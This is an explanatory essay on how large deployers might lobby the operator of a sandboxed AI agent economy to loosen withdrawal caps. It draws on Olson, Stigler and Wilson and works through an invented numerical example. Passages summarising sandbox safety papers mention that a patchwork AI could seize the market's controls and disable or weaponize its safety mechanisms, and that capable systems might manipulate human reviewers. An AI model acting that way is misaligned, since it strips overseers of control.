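# Lobbying and capture of the operators of sandboxed AI agent economies

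## Sandboxed agent economies, their operators and their withdrawal rules

A sandbox economy is a set of linked digital markets, partly separated from the human economy, in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and makes deals to carry it out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform with a stake of $100,000. A deployer is the person or firm that runs such agents in the sandbox and owns what they earn. The operator sets and enforces the sandbox's rules, and may be a company, an industry foundation, token holders acting by vote or a public body. The sum of the balances that deployers hold in the sandbox is the inside value, written V. Since deployers pay their staff and electricity bills in ordinary money, they will want to take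 some of V out. The operator's withdrawal rules set how much can leave, how fast and at what price.

Such rules cost a deployer something every month, and they cost the most to whoever has the most money inside, so a few large deployers may well join together to press the operator to loosen them. Social scientists have studied the general problem for decades. Mancur Olson wrote about which groups manage to organize, George Stigler about how industries come to control the agencies that regulate them, and Albert Hirschman about why some unhappy members of an organization leave while others stay and complain. There is no known case of deployers lobbying the operator of a sandbox economy over withdrawals, and few agent markets are developed enough to produce one. Most of what exists is components, such as the agent payment protocols from Google and the cryptocurrency exchange OKX cited in *SoK*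 (2026), a survey of decentralized agent infrastructure. Claims about how such lobbying would work are therefore inferences from theory or from older institutions that also restricted withdrawals of other people's money.

### Origin and permeability

The term "sandbox economy" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, released in September 2025. The paper classifies agent economies by origin and by boundary. The origin is intentional when someone builds the market on purpose, for example to run experiments safely, and spontaneous when the market emerges as a side effect of many firms adopting agents. The boundary is impermeable when it seals the agents' market off from the human economy, and permeable when people and firms outside can trade across it. The degree of permeability is how much events inside the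 sandbox can affect the outside, and vice versa.

All four combinations are possible. If nobody intervenes, Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and highly permeable economy. They concede that in the extreme case this is no different in practice from AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, but they keep the word "sandbox" to contrast this outcome with markets that people could still choose to design.

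The word "sandbox" has other uses. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists five overlapping types, including digital twins of physical systems, supervised trials that financial regulators run for new products, and test environments where developers try out agents on tools and websites. A sandbox economy, by contrast, is a market whose participants are there to earn. A regulator's trial could host a small sandbox economy, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend such pilots.

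The September paper by Tomašev and colleagues calls a fully impermeable sandbox "useless", because agents have to deal with humans and ordinary businesses, and looks for something between sealed and open. The worry about openness comes from high-frequency trading, where algorithms act faster than people can react and, on the usual account, set off the "flash crash" of 2010. A similar crash in a sufficiently permeable sandbox could spill over into the real economy. One remedy the paper discusses is a separate currency for agents, which holders could exchange for ordinary money under a degree of human oversight. A withdrawal rule belongs at that point of exchange.

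They also argue that permeability results from human choices but that no single actor controls it, and that changing it means solving a collective action problem. A firm that connects its agents directly to outside payment systems makes the boundary a little more porous for everyone, while a firm that holds back alone loses business and barely changes overall permeability.

The operator of a sandbox sets its withdrawal rules, but these only partly determine how permeable the agent economy is as a whole. The operator has much less control over whether a deployer sells an entire account to an outsider for cash, or whether a rival opens a sandbox with no withdrawal limits. Tomašev and colleagues point out that impermeability also depends partly on the sandbox's share of all economic activity, which the operator does not control. A country is more exposed to a sandbox that carries a tenth of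 its commerce under a tight withdrawal cap than to an unused sandbox with a loose cap.

### The leakage problem and the centre that has to manage it

Three months later, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. As a safety measure, they propose keeping such networks inside impermeable or semi-permeable sandbox economies. Besides financial insulation, the design would let agents reach outside data only through vetted gateways and require a person to check code execution, payments and external messages before they took effect in the real world.

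The design has what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The market is useful because it can affect the outside world, but each channel through which it does so could also let dangerous capabilities escape or a failure spread. Closing a channel removes the benefit along with the risk. They offer no formula for this tradeoff and instead propose building and testing different market designs, starting with narrow, controllable uses.

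They treat payments as one output among several, so applying the problem to withdrawals in particular is a small inference. A looser withdrawal rule has real value but also carries some risk, so a deployer's request for one will rarely be obviously absurd. This is a large part of why an operator may find it hard to refuse.

The December design needs someone to run its controls, which include a central directory that ties each agent's cryptographic identity to a legal owner, tamper-proof logs, the means to freeze an offender's stake, and circuit breakers that can slow or halt trading across the whole system. In section 3.4.6, Tomašev and colleagues warn that too much centralization creates a critical vulnerability to capture, because the integrity of the market depends on impartial administration of its core components. Powerful human interests or the patchwork intelligence itself could take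 control and disable the safety mechanisms, bypass them or, at worst, weaponize them. Tomašev and colleagues devote one sentence to a remedy, calling for robust "socio-technical solutions" to keep the governors accountable and incorruptible.

The two-paragraph passage omits who would try to capture an operator, what they would ask for and how the operator would come to agree. It also uses "capture" broadly enough to include outright seizure of the controls. Deployers with millions in a sandboxed economy have little reason to wreck it and are more likely to seek a change to one number in its rules.

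### What a withdrawal rule can do

Neither paper contains a schedule of withdrawal rules. Both propose measures, often for other purposes, that between them suggest four basic forms.

A withdrawal cap limits how much can leave in a given period. If each account may withdraw a share *c* of its opening balance every month, emptying an account or the whole sandbox takes at least 1/*c* months, which is fifty months at 2% and ten months at 10%. This limits the damage from a panic or a theft before people notice and respond. Tomašev and colleagues mention a fairly low limit on exchanging community currencies, the local money that a town or an association issues, so that the benefits stay local. A cap can also vary with the agent. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes tying an agent's economic permissions to its results in tests of robustness against attack. The weakest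 result sets the agent's tier, so that it cannot run up liabilities beyond what its test record supports.

A delay holds a withdrawal for a set time, which allows for inspection, and then releases it in full. In the September paper's oversight scheme, automated adjudicators place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather data, and only the hardest cases go to human experts. However, a delay does not limit the total withdrawn. If every deployer gives thirty days' notice on the same day, all of V leaves thirty days later.

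An operator can charge a fee each time money crosses the sandbox boundary. Tomašev and colleagues discuss small taxes on transactions between agents, modeled on the levy the economist James Tobin proposed to curb rapid currency speculation. Such a fee falls hardest on those who move money most often. At 0.5%, a deployer who takes a sum out once pays 0.5% of it, while one who moves the same sum out every week pays 26% of it over a year. The fee therefore discourages frequent transfers but does little to stop a run, when people will gladly give up half a percent to get out. It also brings in revenue, which gives the operator a financial interest in the volume of transfers.

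Approval means that a person or a trusted system must agree to each withdrawal, or to each large one. It is the most flexible form because a reviewer can ask what the money is for, but it copes worst with scale. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers, and that checking becomes infeasible at high volumes. Approval also depends on judgement, so an operator can loosen it by approving requests more readily, without changing the rule.

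Operators can combine these. The circuit breakers in the December paper work in tiers, starting with higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents and ending with a pause on all non-essential activity.

### What counts as capture

Capture is a steady shift in a rule-maker's decisions toward a regulated group and away from the interest the rules were meant to serve. This adapts a definition that Carpenter and Moss (2014) wrote with public agencies in mind in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition requires regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A rule that happens to suit the industry does not by itself show capture, because it could also result from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or a mistake.

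The public interest is hard to define even for a government agency, and a private operator may owe the public no particular duty. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes passed by a legislature and upheld by the courts. The nearest counterpart in a sandbox is the operator's stated purpose when it adopted the rule, such as protecting small holders from runs. If the operator stated no purpose, or its charter is vague, critics have no standard to judge its conduct against.

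Stigler and the other early theorists mostly had in mind industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Pressure to loosen withdrawals instead fits what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which firms get a rule weakened in its formulation, application or enforcement. They also treat capture as a matter of degree ("not a binary situation", as Carpenter put it on a panel that The Regulatory Review covered). Under weak capture, the weakened rule still does more good than having no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Raising a withdrawal cap from 2% to 10% under pressure is probably weak capture, if ten months' protection is still better than none.

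The process of capture "need not be a corrupt one", according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation drifts over time toward concentrated industry groups because they have more resources than the diffuse public and more reason to use them. The drift is stronger where technology moves fast, where the industry knows more than its regulator and where a few firms hold most of the resources. An agent market with a handful of large deployers would plausibly meet all three conditions.

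Other things can produce the same loosened rule, or the same money leaving. Suppose a deployer pays a clerk to let through a withdrawal above the cap. That is bribery: the rule stands and one firm escapes it. Campos and Giovannoni, in *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes*, build their account of when firms bribe and when they lobby on whether a firm seeks influence with rule-makers or with rule-enforcers. Where software enforces the cap there may be no clerk to pay, and one would expect the effort to shift toward whoever can rewrite the rule. (Paying that person would be bribery and, if it went on, a means of capture as well.)

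Deployers might also use ordinary persuasion, showing the operator that the cap keeps them from paying suppliers and that the resulting failures hurt small holders too. If the operator agrees on the merits, it has served the rule's purpose and this is not capture, though an outsider may need good evidence to tell the difference.

An operator may also loosen withdrawal rules out of self-interest, since looser withdrawals may attract deposits, and deposits bring fees. Raising the cap for that reason may harm small holders, but it is not capture, because no deployer influenced the decision. The distinction is less clear if the large deployers own the operator, or if the operator loosens the rule because it guesses that they are about to leave. A guess made without pressure from the deployers falls outside the definition, since the industry has done nothing. Carpenter and Moss accept that their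 high bar may lead them to under-diagnose capture, arguing that people currently over-diagnose it far more often.

### The model sandbox

The table gives one example with fixed numbers so that readers can follow the argument in dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Feature of the model sandbox | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Inside value, V | $100 million |
| Large deployers | 5, each with 12% of V ($12 million) |
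| Small deployers | 4,000, each with $10,000 |
| Present rule | each account may withdraw 2% of its opening balance a month |
| Proposed rule | 10% of opening balance a month |
| One year of the proposed rule, for a large deployer | a gain worth 2% of its balance |
| The same year, for a small deployer | a net loss of 3% of its balance (2% gained in liquidity, 5% lost in expected runs) |
| The same year, for people outside | a loss of 1% of V in all |
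| Cost of a campaign to change the rule | $150,000 a year |

The opening balance is the amount in the account at the start, and withdrawals do not change it. Under the present rule, a large deployer can withdraw up to $240,000 a month and a small one up to $200. The proposed rule would raise these limits to $1.2 million and $1,000. If everyone withdrew the maximum, the monthly outflow would rise from $2 million to $10 million.

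The 2% gain is the value to large deployers of being able to use their own money sooner. A run is a rush to withdraw in which the last to leave recover less than their balance, for example because the inside currency falls in price as everyone sells it. The model assigns that loss to small deployers and treats the 2% as already net of any run losses to large deployers, on the assumption that large deployers watch the market more closely and withdraw earlier. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, which is consistent with this assumption but doesn't show that such agents would withdraw first in a run.

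The assumption that matters most is that small deployers' expected run losses are 5%. If those losses were below 2%, small deployers would also gain from the looser rule, and only outsiders would lose. The 1% assumed for outsiders represents spillover into the ordinary economy, which nobody has measured for a market of AI agents.

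## Working out who gains, who pays and who will organize

Predicting a campaign over the withdrawal cap requires converting the model sandbox's percentages into dollars gained or lost by each deployer, because each deployer looks at its own account when deciding whether to pay for lobbying.

### Drawing up the ledger

The analyst takes the current rule and one specific change to it, then lists everyone the change would affect, including people who hold no balance in the sandbox. For each group, the stake per member is the typical balance times the yearly percentage gain or loss, and the group's stake is that figure times the number of members. The analyst then adds the cost of a campaign. For a rise in the cap from 2% to 10% a month, the model gives these results.

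| Group | Members | Balance each | Yearly effect per member | Yearly effect on the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large deployers | 5 | $12 million | +$240,000 | +$1.2 million |
| Small deployers | 4,000 | $10,000 | −$300 | −$1.2 million |
| People outside | unspecified | none | tiny | −$1 million |

Gains and losses inside the sandbox cancel out, so the world's net loss is the $1 million a year that the change costs those outside it. These totals are a poor guide to who will fight over the change, because five firms have $240,000 each at stake while 4,000 have only $300 each.

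The number of members may be the hardest column to fill in for a real sandbox. A deployer that runs 300 agents, each with its own account, looks like 300 small holders, so the operator has to group balances by owner, and outsiders can know only what the operator publishes. Tomašev and colleagues want a directory that ties each agent to a legal owner for safety reasons, and the operator could also use it to group balances.

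The percentages are less certain than the balances. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of a book on regulatory politics, repeats another reviewer's objection, made by Peter Schuck, that often no one knows how the costs and benefits of a rule will fall. In the sandbox, the gains of large deployers are easier to estimate than the losses of small ones. A large deployer can work out what faster withdrawals are worth to it from what it pays to borrow, but small deployers' losses in a run are a guess because the run hasn't happened. If those losses came to 3% of balances instead of the assumed 5%, each small deployer would have a net loss of $100 a year, and at 9% it would have a net loss of $700. It makes sense to run the ledger at both ends of such a range.

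### Why the small deployers are left with the losses

The 5% is an average over good and bad years. For example, it could reflect a one-in-four chance each year of a run in which the typical small deployer loses a fifth of its balance.

Suppose a rumour starts, and outside buyers will take $6 million of the sandbox's currency that month at close to full price, and any more only at a steep discount. Under the 2% cap, at most $2 million can leave, so all of it sells at a good price and nobody gains by being quick. Under the 10% cap, up to $10 million can leave. The five large deployers can sell $6 million between them on the first morning, using up the good offers, and the small deployers' $4 million then sells at the discount. Much of the protection that the 2% cap gives slow holders comes from removing the advantage of selling first.

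Large deployers have a reason to be quicker than small ones, even if their agents are no cleverer. A system that watches the market day and night might cost, say, $20,000 a year, which is a sixth of one percent of a $12 million balance but twice a small deployer's $10,000 balance. Tomašev and colleagues add that having the best agents, the most computing power and the best information may be a larger advantage among agents than among people, because agents can deal with one another much more often.

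Small deployers might close much of that gap by subscribing to a shared monitoring service for a few dollars a month. A large seller also lowers the price it receives as it sells, while a small one can leave unnoticed. An operator with records of an earlier scare should check who withdrew on which day and use those dates in place of the model's assumption.

### Wilson's four cases

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. His names for the four combinations are still used. A Stanford teaching page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives an American example of each, and it is easy to invent a sandbox example for each as well.

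| Benefits go to | Costs fall on | Wilson's name | American example | Sandbox example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| few | many | client politics | rivers and harbors projects | raising the cap, as in the model |
| many | few | entrepreneurial politics | closing loopholes | cutting the cap back after a run |
| few | few | interest group politics | telecommunications | letting traders' withdrawals go ahead of lenders' |
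| many | many | majoritarian politics | welfare increases | a small charge on every account to build a reserve against runs |

Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes the politics Wilson expected from different distributions of gains and losses. Where a few gain at the expense of many, the winners avoid publicity because it might provoke the losers to organize. If a controversy starts, they defend the arrangement on grounds such as safety or fraud prevention. Where one small group gains at another's expense, the result resembles a contract that both sides keep trying to renegotiate, in public and often in court. Where a few would lose and many would gain, a politician can build a reputation by attacking an identifiable villain, and has little reason to compromise because the moral appeal attracts support.

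A campaign to raise the withdrawal cap belongs in the first row, so on Wilson's account it would be quiet and probably presented as a technical adjustment. A tight cap is most likely to return by the route in the second row, in which someone with an audience takes up the small deployers' losses after a run has made them visible.

The classification depends on the starting point. Gustavsson illustrates this with Swedish income tax. Compared with a flat tax, a high top rate takes from the few and gives to the many. But when the question is whether to cut a bracket from 65% to 60%, the people arguing about it see a benefit for a few that the majority must pay for. Similarly, compared with having no cap, a withdrawal cap burdens five firms to protect thousands, and large deployers will naturally describe it that way. Compared with the present 2% cap, a looser one favours five firms. Today's rule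 is the better baseline for predicting who will lobby, because it is what each deployer would give up or escape, but that does not make it the fairer rule.

Wilson also distinguished new policies from amendments to old ones. He thought government takes on an important new task only after opinion has changed, often because of a dramatic event, and that organized groups can seldom change opinion on their own. Amendments depend much more on who gains and who loses. If the same is true of sandboxes, an operator will find it easiest to adopt a strict cap at launch or just after a crash, and lobbying over the cap's percentage will come later.

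### Olson's argument

Wilson's cases describe who stands to gain or lose, but not whether those people will act. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that a large group will not necessarily act on a shared interest, even if every member is rational and wants the same thing. Before then, it was usual to assume that it would.

Olson called something a collective good if, once one member of a group has it, it cannot feasibly be kept from the rest. A higher cap written into the general rules is a collective good for every deployer who wants to withdraw faster, because the software will apply it to all accounts, whoever paid for the campaign. Each deployer would therefore like the campaign to happen but would like somebody else to pay for it, which is the free-rider problem. Olson compared this to a firm in a competitive industry, which would welcome a higher price but has no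 reason to restrict its own output to get one. He also noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite patriotism and the evident usefulness of law and order.

Whether a group gets its collective good depends on how the gain is divided. Let G be the yearly gain to the whole group if the rule changes, C the cost of getting it changed, and F the fraction of G that goes to one particular member. (Olson's own symbol for G is a V with a subscript, but V already stands for the inside value.) If that member pays for everything alone, it ends up with F × G − C. This is positive whenever

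F > C / G.

A member will act alone if its share of the group's gain is worth more than the cost of acting. Group size matters mainly because each member's share is usually smaller in a larger group.

The member will keep paying for more of the good until its own share of the gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. The group as a whole would want to continue until the entire gain from one more unit equalled the cost. So even a group that gets its good will usually get too little of it.

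Olson divided groups into three kinds on this basis. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain even by paying the full cost, so the good will presumably be provided, perhaps without any organization. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for the others to notice when someone stops contributing. It may or may not obtain the good, and it cannot do so without some coordination. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so nobody contributes unless someone offers a separate reward or threatens a penalty. Olson called these rewards and penalties selective incentives because they apply differently to contributors and non-contributors.

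### Five large deployers

For the large deployers in the model, G is $1.2 million and C is $150,000, so C / G is 12.5%. Each of the five gets 20% of the gain, or $240,000. They form a privileged group because any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $90,000 ahead.

A campaign may still not happen. Olson noted that a privileged group can stall if every member expects another to go first, though he doubted that they would all keep making this mistake. Suppose the five deployers decide at the same moment without talking to each other. One that campaigns nets $90,000. One that waits gets the full $240,000 if at least one of the other four campaigns. Waiting and campaigning are equally attractive when the chance of that is 37.5%, which happens if each of the others campaigns with a probability of about 11%. If all five campaign with that probability, nobody campaigns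 in 56% of years. But firms that meet regularly can agree to pay $30,000 each, and five firms are few enough to do this.

The model ignores the risk that a campaign fails. A lone campaigner spends $150,000 for a gain of $240,000, so it needs a 62.5% chance of success to break even. If all five share the bill, each needs only 12.5%. An association therefore lets large deployers pursue requests that are too unlikely to succeed for any of them to try alone, and an operator who sees an association forming should expect more ambitious requests.

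The five might then also ask for a cap above 10%. Suppose another $100,000 would raise it to 15%, and that this would be worth $400,000 a year to the five together. Each would get $80,000, so none would pay the $100,000 alone, although the group would get back four times what it spent. Organizing therefore lets large deployers push further than they would if each could free ride on the others.

If the large deployers are of unequal size, the burden falls on the largest. Suppose one has $36 million and four have $6 million each, which keeps the total at $60 million. The first would gain $720,000 a year from a looser cap and the others $120,000 each. Only the first would act alone, and the other four would get the looser cap for nothing. Olson called this a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added that he meant no moral judgement by the word. The largest firm can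 threaten to stop unless the others contribute, but the threat isn't very credible because that firm would lose the most by carrying it out. The largest balance is therefore a better guide to an operator's exposure than the average balance.

How evenly the money is spread among the large deployers then determines which of Olson's groups they belong to. The next table divides the same combined balance of $60 million among more firms.

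| Large deployers | Balance each | Yearly gain each | Fewest who could cover $150,000 out of their gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $12 million | $240,000 | 1 |
| 8 | $7.5 million | $150,000 | 1, with nothing to spare |
| 10 | $6 million | $120,000 | 2 |
| 20 | $3 million | $60,000 | 3 |
| 60 | $1 million | $20,000 | 8 |

A deployer passes Olson's test with any balance above $7.5 million, which is 7.5% of V today and a smaller share if the sandbox grows. If there are ten equal firms, none of them will lobby alone, though any two could do so together. They form an intermediate group, and whether it lobbies depends on facts that aren't in the ledger, such as whether the firms already belong to the same trade association. Olson observed that a group organized for another purpose has already met the cost of organizing.

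### Four thousand small deployers

The small deployers stand to lose $1.2 million in total, the same amount the large ones stand to gain. If each small deployer paid $37.50, together they could match the $150,000 campaign and protect $300 each. By Olson's reasoning, they will not do this, even though it would be an excellent investment.

A small deployer's $37.50 pays for one four-thousandth of the defence. If the defence succeeds without that money, the deployer keeps its $300 anyway, and if the defence fails, the money is gone. A deployer that gave up its entire $300 stake would cover only 0.2% of the cost, so it would take 500 such deployers to match what one large deployer can spend at a profit. The small deployers would also have to find one another, while the large ones could organize on a conference call. If reaching each small deployer's owner and explaining the issue costs $20, that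 adds $80,000 before any lobbying starts and raises the number of whole stakes needed to 767.

Software could run a conditional pledge drive, in which each member promises $37.50 and pays only if enough others promise too. Olson considered a scheme of this kind and was not persuaded that it would solve the free-rider problem. If the drive needs less than full participation, each member can hope that the others will reach the target. If it needs everyone, any single member can hold out and demand to be paid for agreeing. A pledge drive does remove the fear of paying for an effort that too few others support, which may be of some use to a group that already has a mailing list.

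According to Olson, an organization can pay for lobbying by selling members something they cannot get without joining. His best example is the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' organization and one of the largest lobbies in the United States in his day. Farmers who joined their county bureau got priority for help from a government adviser. Membership reached 466,000 in 1921 but fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the organization was helping to pass laws that farmers liked. Olson attributes the fall to an agreement that had restricted how much the advisers could do for members alone. Membership later recovered, to 1,275,000 in 1947, as state bureaus copied a plan from Illinois, where the bureau controlled insurance and supply companies and normally reserved the benefits of doing business with them for its members.

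A small deployers' association could try the same thing by selling its members cover against run losses, or the shared monitoring service mentioned above, with dues included in the price. Members would join for the service, and their dues would also pay for lobbying. This idea extrapolates from farm insurance to a market that barely exists, and it requires someone willing to run the business before it has any members.

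### How well this predicts who lobbies

Much of Olson's evidence on business comes from mid-twentieth-century American trade associations. Of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In nearly half of trade associations, a handful of members bore close to 50% of the cost, as one would expect if the largest firms pay for the rest. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to represent manufacturing as a whole, had a few thousand members, and about 5% of them supplied half the money. These figures support the theory's account of who organizes better than its account of who wins. The manufacturers' association often failed to stop bills it opposed, and Olson concluded that business groups are strong on narrow questions that no one else follows but not especially strong on broad ones. By that reasoning, they would be strong on a question as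 narrow as a withdrawal cap.

Selective incentives make the theory hard to refute. Nearly every large organization gives its members something, so an analyst can usually find a reward that explains why people joined. The Farm Bureau figures are more convincing than most because membership fell when the private benefits shrank and rose when they grew, apparently regardless of how popular the bureau's policies were.

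In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls a harder case, a plan he worked on in 1970 and 1971 to deregulate American freight transport. More competition would have helped the financially troubled railroads and the businesses that shipped goods, while truckers and their union stood to lose. The railroads hardly lobbied, although on a simple reading of Olson they should have organized more readily than the trucking firms, which were smaller and more numerous. The truckers and the union lobbied hard. Most members of the House of Representatives had a few truckers and a union branch in their district, so the House Republican leader, Gerald Ford, had the plan dropped. A few years later, as president, Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years of that request everything on the 1971 agenda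 had become law.

This partly agrees with Olson, who thought that unions depend on compulsory membership and so escape the free-rider problem. The railroads' silence is harder to reconcile with his theory. Peltzman explains it by saying that interest groups invest in learning to live with existing rules, and prefer "the devil they knew" even when a change would probably help them. If he is right, deployers campaigning for a looser cap start at a disadvantage not counted in the $240,000, because they are asking for change. Small deployers would have the status quo on their side, but they would still need to notice the proposal in time, whereas the truckers had a union to do that for them.

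Olson's theory does not imply that small groups prefer more regulation to less. Kahn (1990) made this point in *The Politics of Unregulation* against economists who had used the theory to argue for barriers to government action. The advantages that help an industry obtain a rule also help it block or remove one, and he cites how cotton and textile interests helped weaken standards for flammable fabrics. That case is a closer precedent for a withdrawal cap than cases in which an industry sought a rule, since the large deployers want the cap relaxed.

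The free-rider argument is also weaker when people can contribute in small ways. The model assumes that influence costs the same whoever buys it. In practice almost anyone can spare ten minutes, and 4,000 people who each write one angry message may do more than a consultant on $150,000. The calculation would also change for both sides if AI agents made campaigns much cheaper. A loss of $300 is also not trivial. The Beacon's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* illustrates the usual case with a rule that costs a million customers $5 each and gives one firm $5 million. Few people would look into a $5 loss, but a small deployer about to lose 3% of its balance might, if it understood that the proposal would have that effect.

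Wilson distrusted single-cause explanations and found the idea that agencies simply serve the firms they regulate much too simple. According to DeLong, Wilson gave considerable weight to professional norms and to what officials had learned in college. The ledger therefore shows who has a reason to organize, but an analyst still has to check whether they have.

### Asking for an exemption instead

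Instead of seeking a change in the general rule, a large deployer can ask the operator to raise only its own withdrawal limit to 10% a month and keep the 2% cap for everyone else.

The exemption is a private good. Only the firm that gets it benefits, so other firms have nothing to free ride on. A large deployer that did nothing about the general rule could still hope to collect $240,000 at someone else's expense, but it would gain nothing from an exemption it didn't seek. Paying $150,000 for a gain of $240,000 is then an easy decision, and the five firms no longer wait for one another to act. Olson called a firm with a political interest unique to itself a "group of one" and considered it even better placed than a privileged group. He thought that the ordinary rules of the market apply to such a firm, and mentioned the lawyers and former officials in Washington who help individual firms for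 a fee.

The exemption may also be worth more to a large deployer than the general rule. In quiet months the deployer does not care whether others can also withdraw quickly, but in a run they compete with it for the few good offers outside. Olson distinguished groups that welcome more members from groups, such as the firms in a market, whose members would each like the others to leave. Deployers are the first kind of group until a run starts and the second kind afterwards. A deployer that expects a run therefore has good reason to want to be the only one that can withdraw quickly.

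An exemption for one account is also likely to be easier to obtain than the general change. It raises the most that can leave in a month from $2 million to $2.96 million, where the general change would raise it to $10 million, so the operator can tell itself that little has changed. Small deployers may never hear of it. But if the other four large deployers ask for the same treatment, the possible outflow reaches $6.8 million a month, more than halfway to the $10 million limit, while the published cap is still 2%. Someone judging an operator's exposure should ask for the list of exceptions as well as the rule.

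A deployer with an exemption takes on a new risk. The Beacon argues that firms that rely on a regulatory favour become dependent on whoever can withdraw it, and gives the example of Disney, which Florida allowed in 1967 to run what amounted to its own local government. In 2022 the company opposed a bill that the state's governor and legislature supported, and the legislature took the privilege away. An exempt deployer would likewise have to stay on good terms with the operator to keep its fast exit. A higher cap in the general rules is harder to take back from one firm, so some large deployers might still prefer to pay for a change that everyone can use.

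## When an operator gives way

A deployer's lobbying succeeds only if the operator agrees. Economists who study why rule-makers grant lobbyists' requests mostly start from what the rule-maker gets in return. They were writing about governments, so any application of their arguments to the private operator of an agent market is an inference.

### Regulation as something bought and sold

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can compel people, which no private firm may do, and an industry can profit if the state uses that power in its favor. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. He granted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry, and thought the same theory could explain them.

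Stigler listed four things an industry may ask for: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes or in favour of complements (butter producers want less margarine and more bread), and fixed prices. A cash subsidy, though attractive, would draw in new firms to claim a share of it. Import quotas for American oil refiners cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

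A looser withdrawal rule is not on the list, since it lifts a restriction on the deployers themselves. Stigler's point about newcomers still suggests why large deployers might prefer it to a rebate on fees. If the operator sets aside a fixed sum for rebates, each new deployer takes a share of it. A withdrawal cap of 10% of a deployer's own balance is worth about the same to that deployer however many others have it, at least until a run, when they all compete to withdraw.

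Stigler thought that political parties, which supply regulation, need votes and resources, and that an industry seeking regulation must be ready to provide both. Resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He conjectured that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a firm can reward a congressman by hiring his law practice, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. Voters rarely punish this because each policy costs most of them little and learning about it takes effort.

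The operator of a sandbox seldom faces an election, so large deployers would mostly offer it resources, such as fees, deposits or engineers' time. One of the limits Stigler saw on what an industry gets may also apply here. Small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would give them. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8%. An operator that needs wide support might similarly pair a higher cap with something for small accounts, such as the right to withdraw the first $1,000 at once.

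### How good Stigler's evidence is

By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railroads, which were losing freight to trucks, had reason to want low limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found that limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks were little threat over long distances) and where more of the highways had a good surface. All three relationships were statistically significant.

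His results on occupational licensing were weaker. He expected a state to license an occupation such as barbering earlier if its members made up more of the workforce and if more of them lived in large cities, where organizing is easier. Every statistically significant coefficient had the expected sign, but more than half of the coefficients were not significant, and when he pooled the occupations only the effect of cities was significant. Veterinarians' customers, livestock farmers, are a well-defined group, and states with a lot of livestock licensed veterinarians later. This suggests that organized customers can delay a rule that would cost them money.

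Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat Carpenter's objection that the truck figures also fit a theory in which states serve the public. Rail hauls are long where people live far apart, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a conscientious legislature would set looser limits in the same states. They also point out that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of the article, and that industries fought much of the new environmental regulation and lost. In their view it would still be unfair to treat Stigler's theory as an iron law, because he wrote that large industries do not always get what they want.

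In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman similarly accepts that capture fits Stigler's cases of trucking and licensing but finds the growth of "social regulation" hard to explain away as an exception. A withdrawal cap governs who can sell and when, like the old economic regulation, but its purpose, protecting against runs, is closer to that of social regulation such as safety rules.

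Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, criticised an older theory from political science, in which an agency starts out serving the public and the regulated industry slowly conquers it. He thought bargaining described the relationship better than conquest, and asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency had not prevented its creation. Regulation could also become less favourable to an industry over time. The railroads supported the 1887 act that set up federal railroad regulation because it protected their cartels, but later amendments seem to have been less favourable to them. Posner found Stigler's version of capture theory the most promising, though he saw significant weaknesses in it.

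Two of Posner's objections matter for sandboxes. Customers, as well as regulated firms, can influence an agency, and often have. When one agency regulates several industries with opposed interests, as the federal transport regulator did with truckers, railroads and barge lines, the theory of conquest does not predict which one will win. The five large deployers in the model sandbox all want a higher cap, but in a real one some might be lenders whose loans are at risk when borrowers can leave quickly. An operator can more easily refuse to raise the cap when its large deployers disagree.

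### Why the five may get 6% and not 10%

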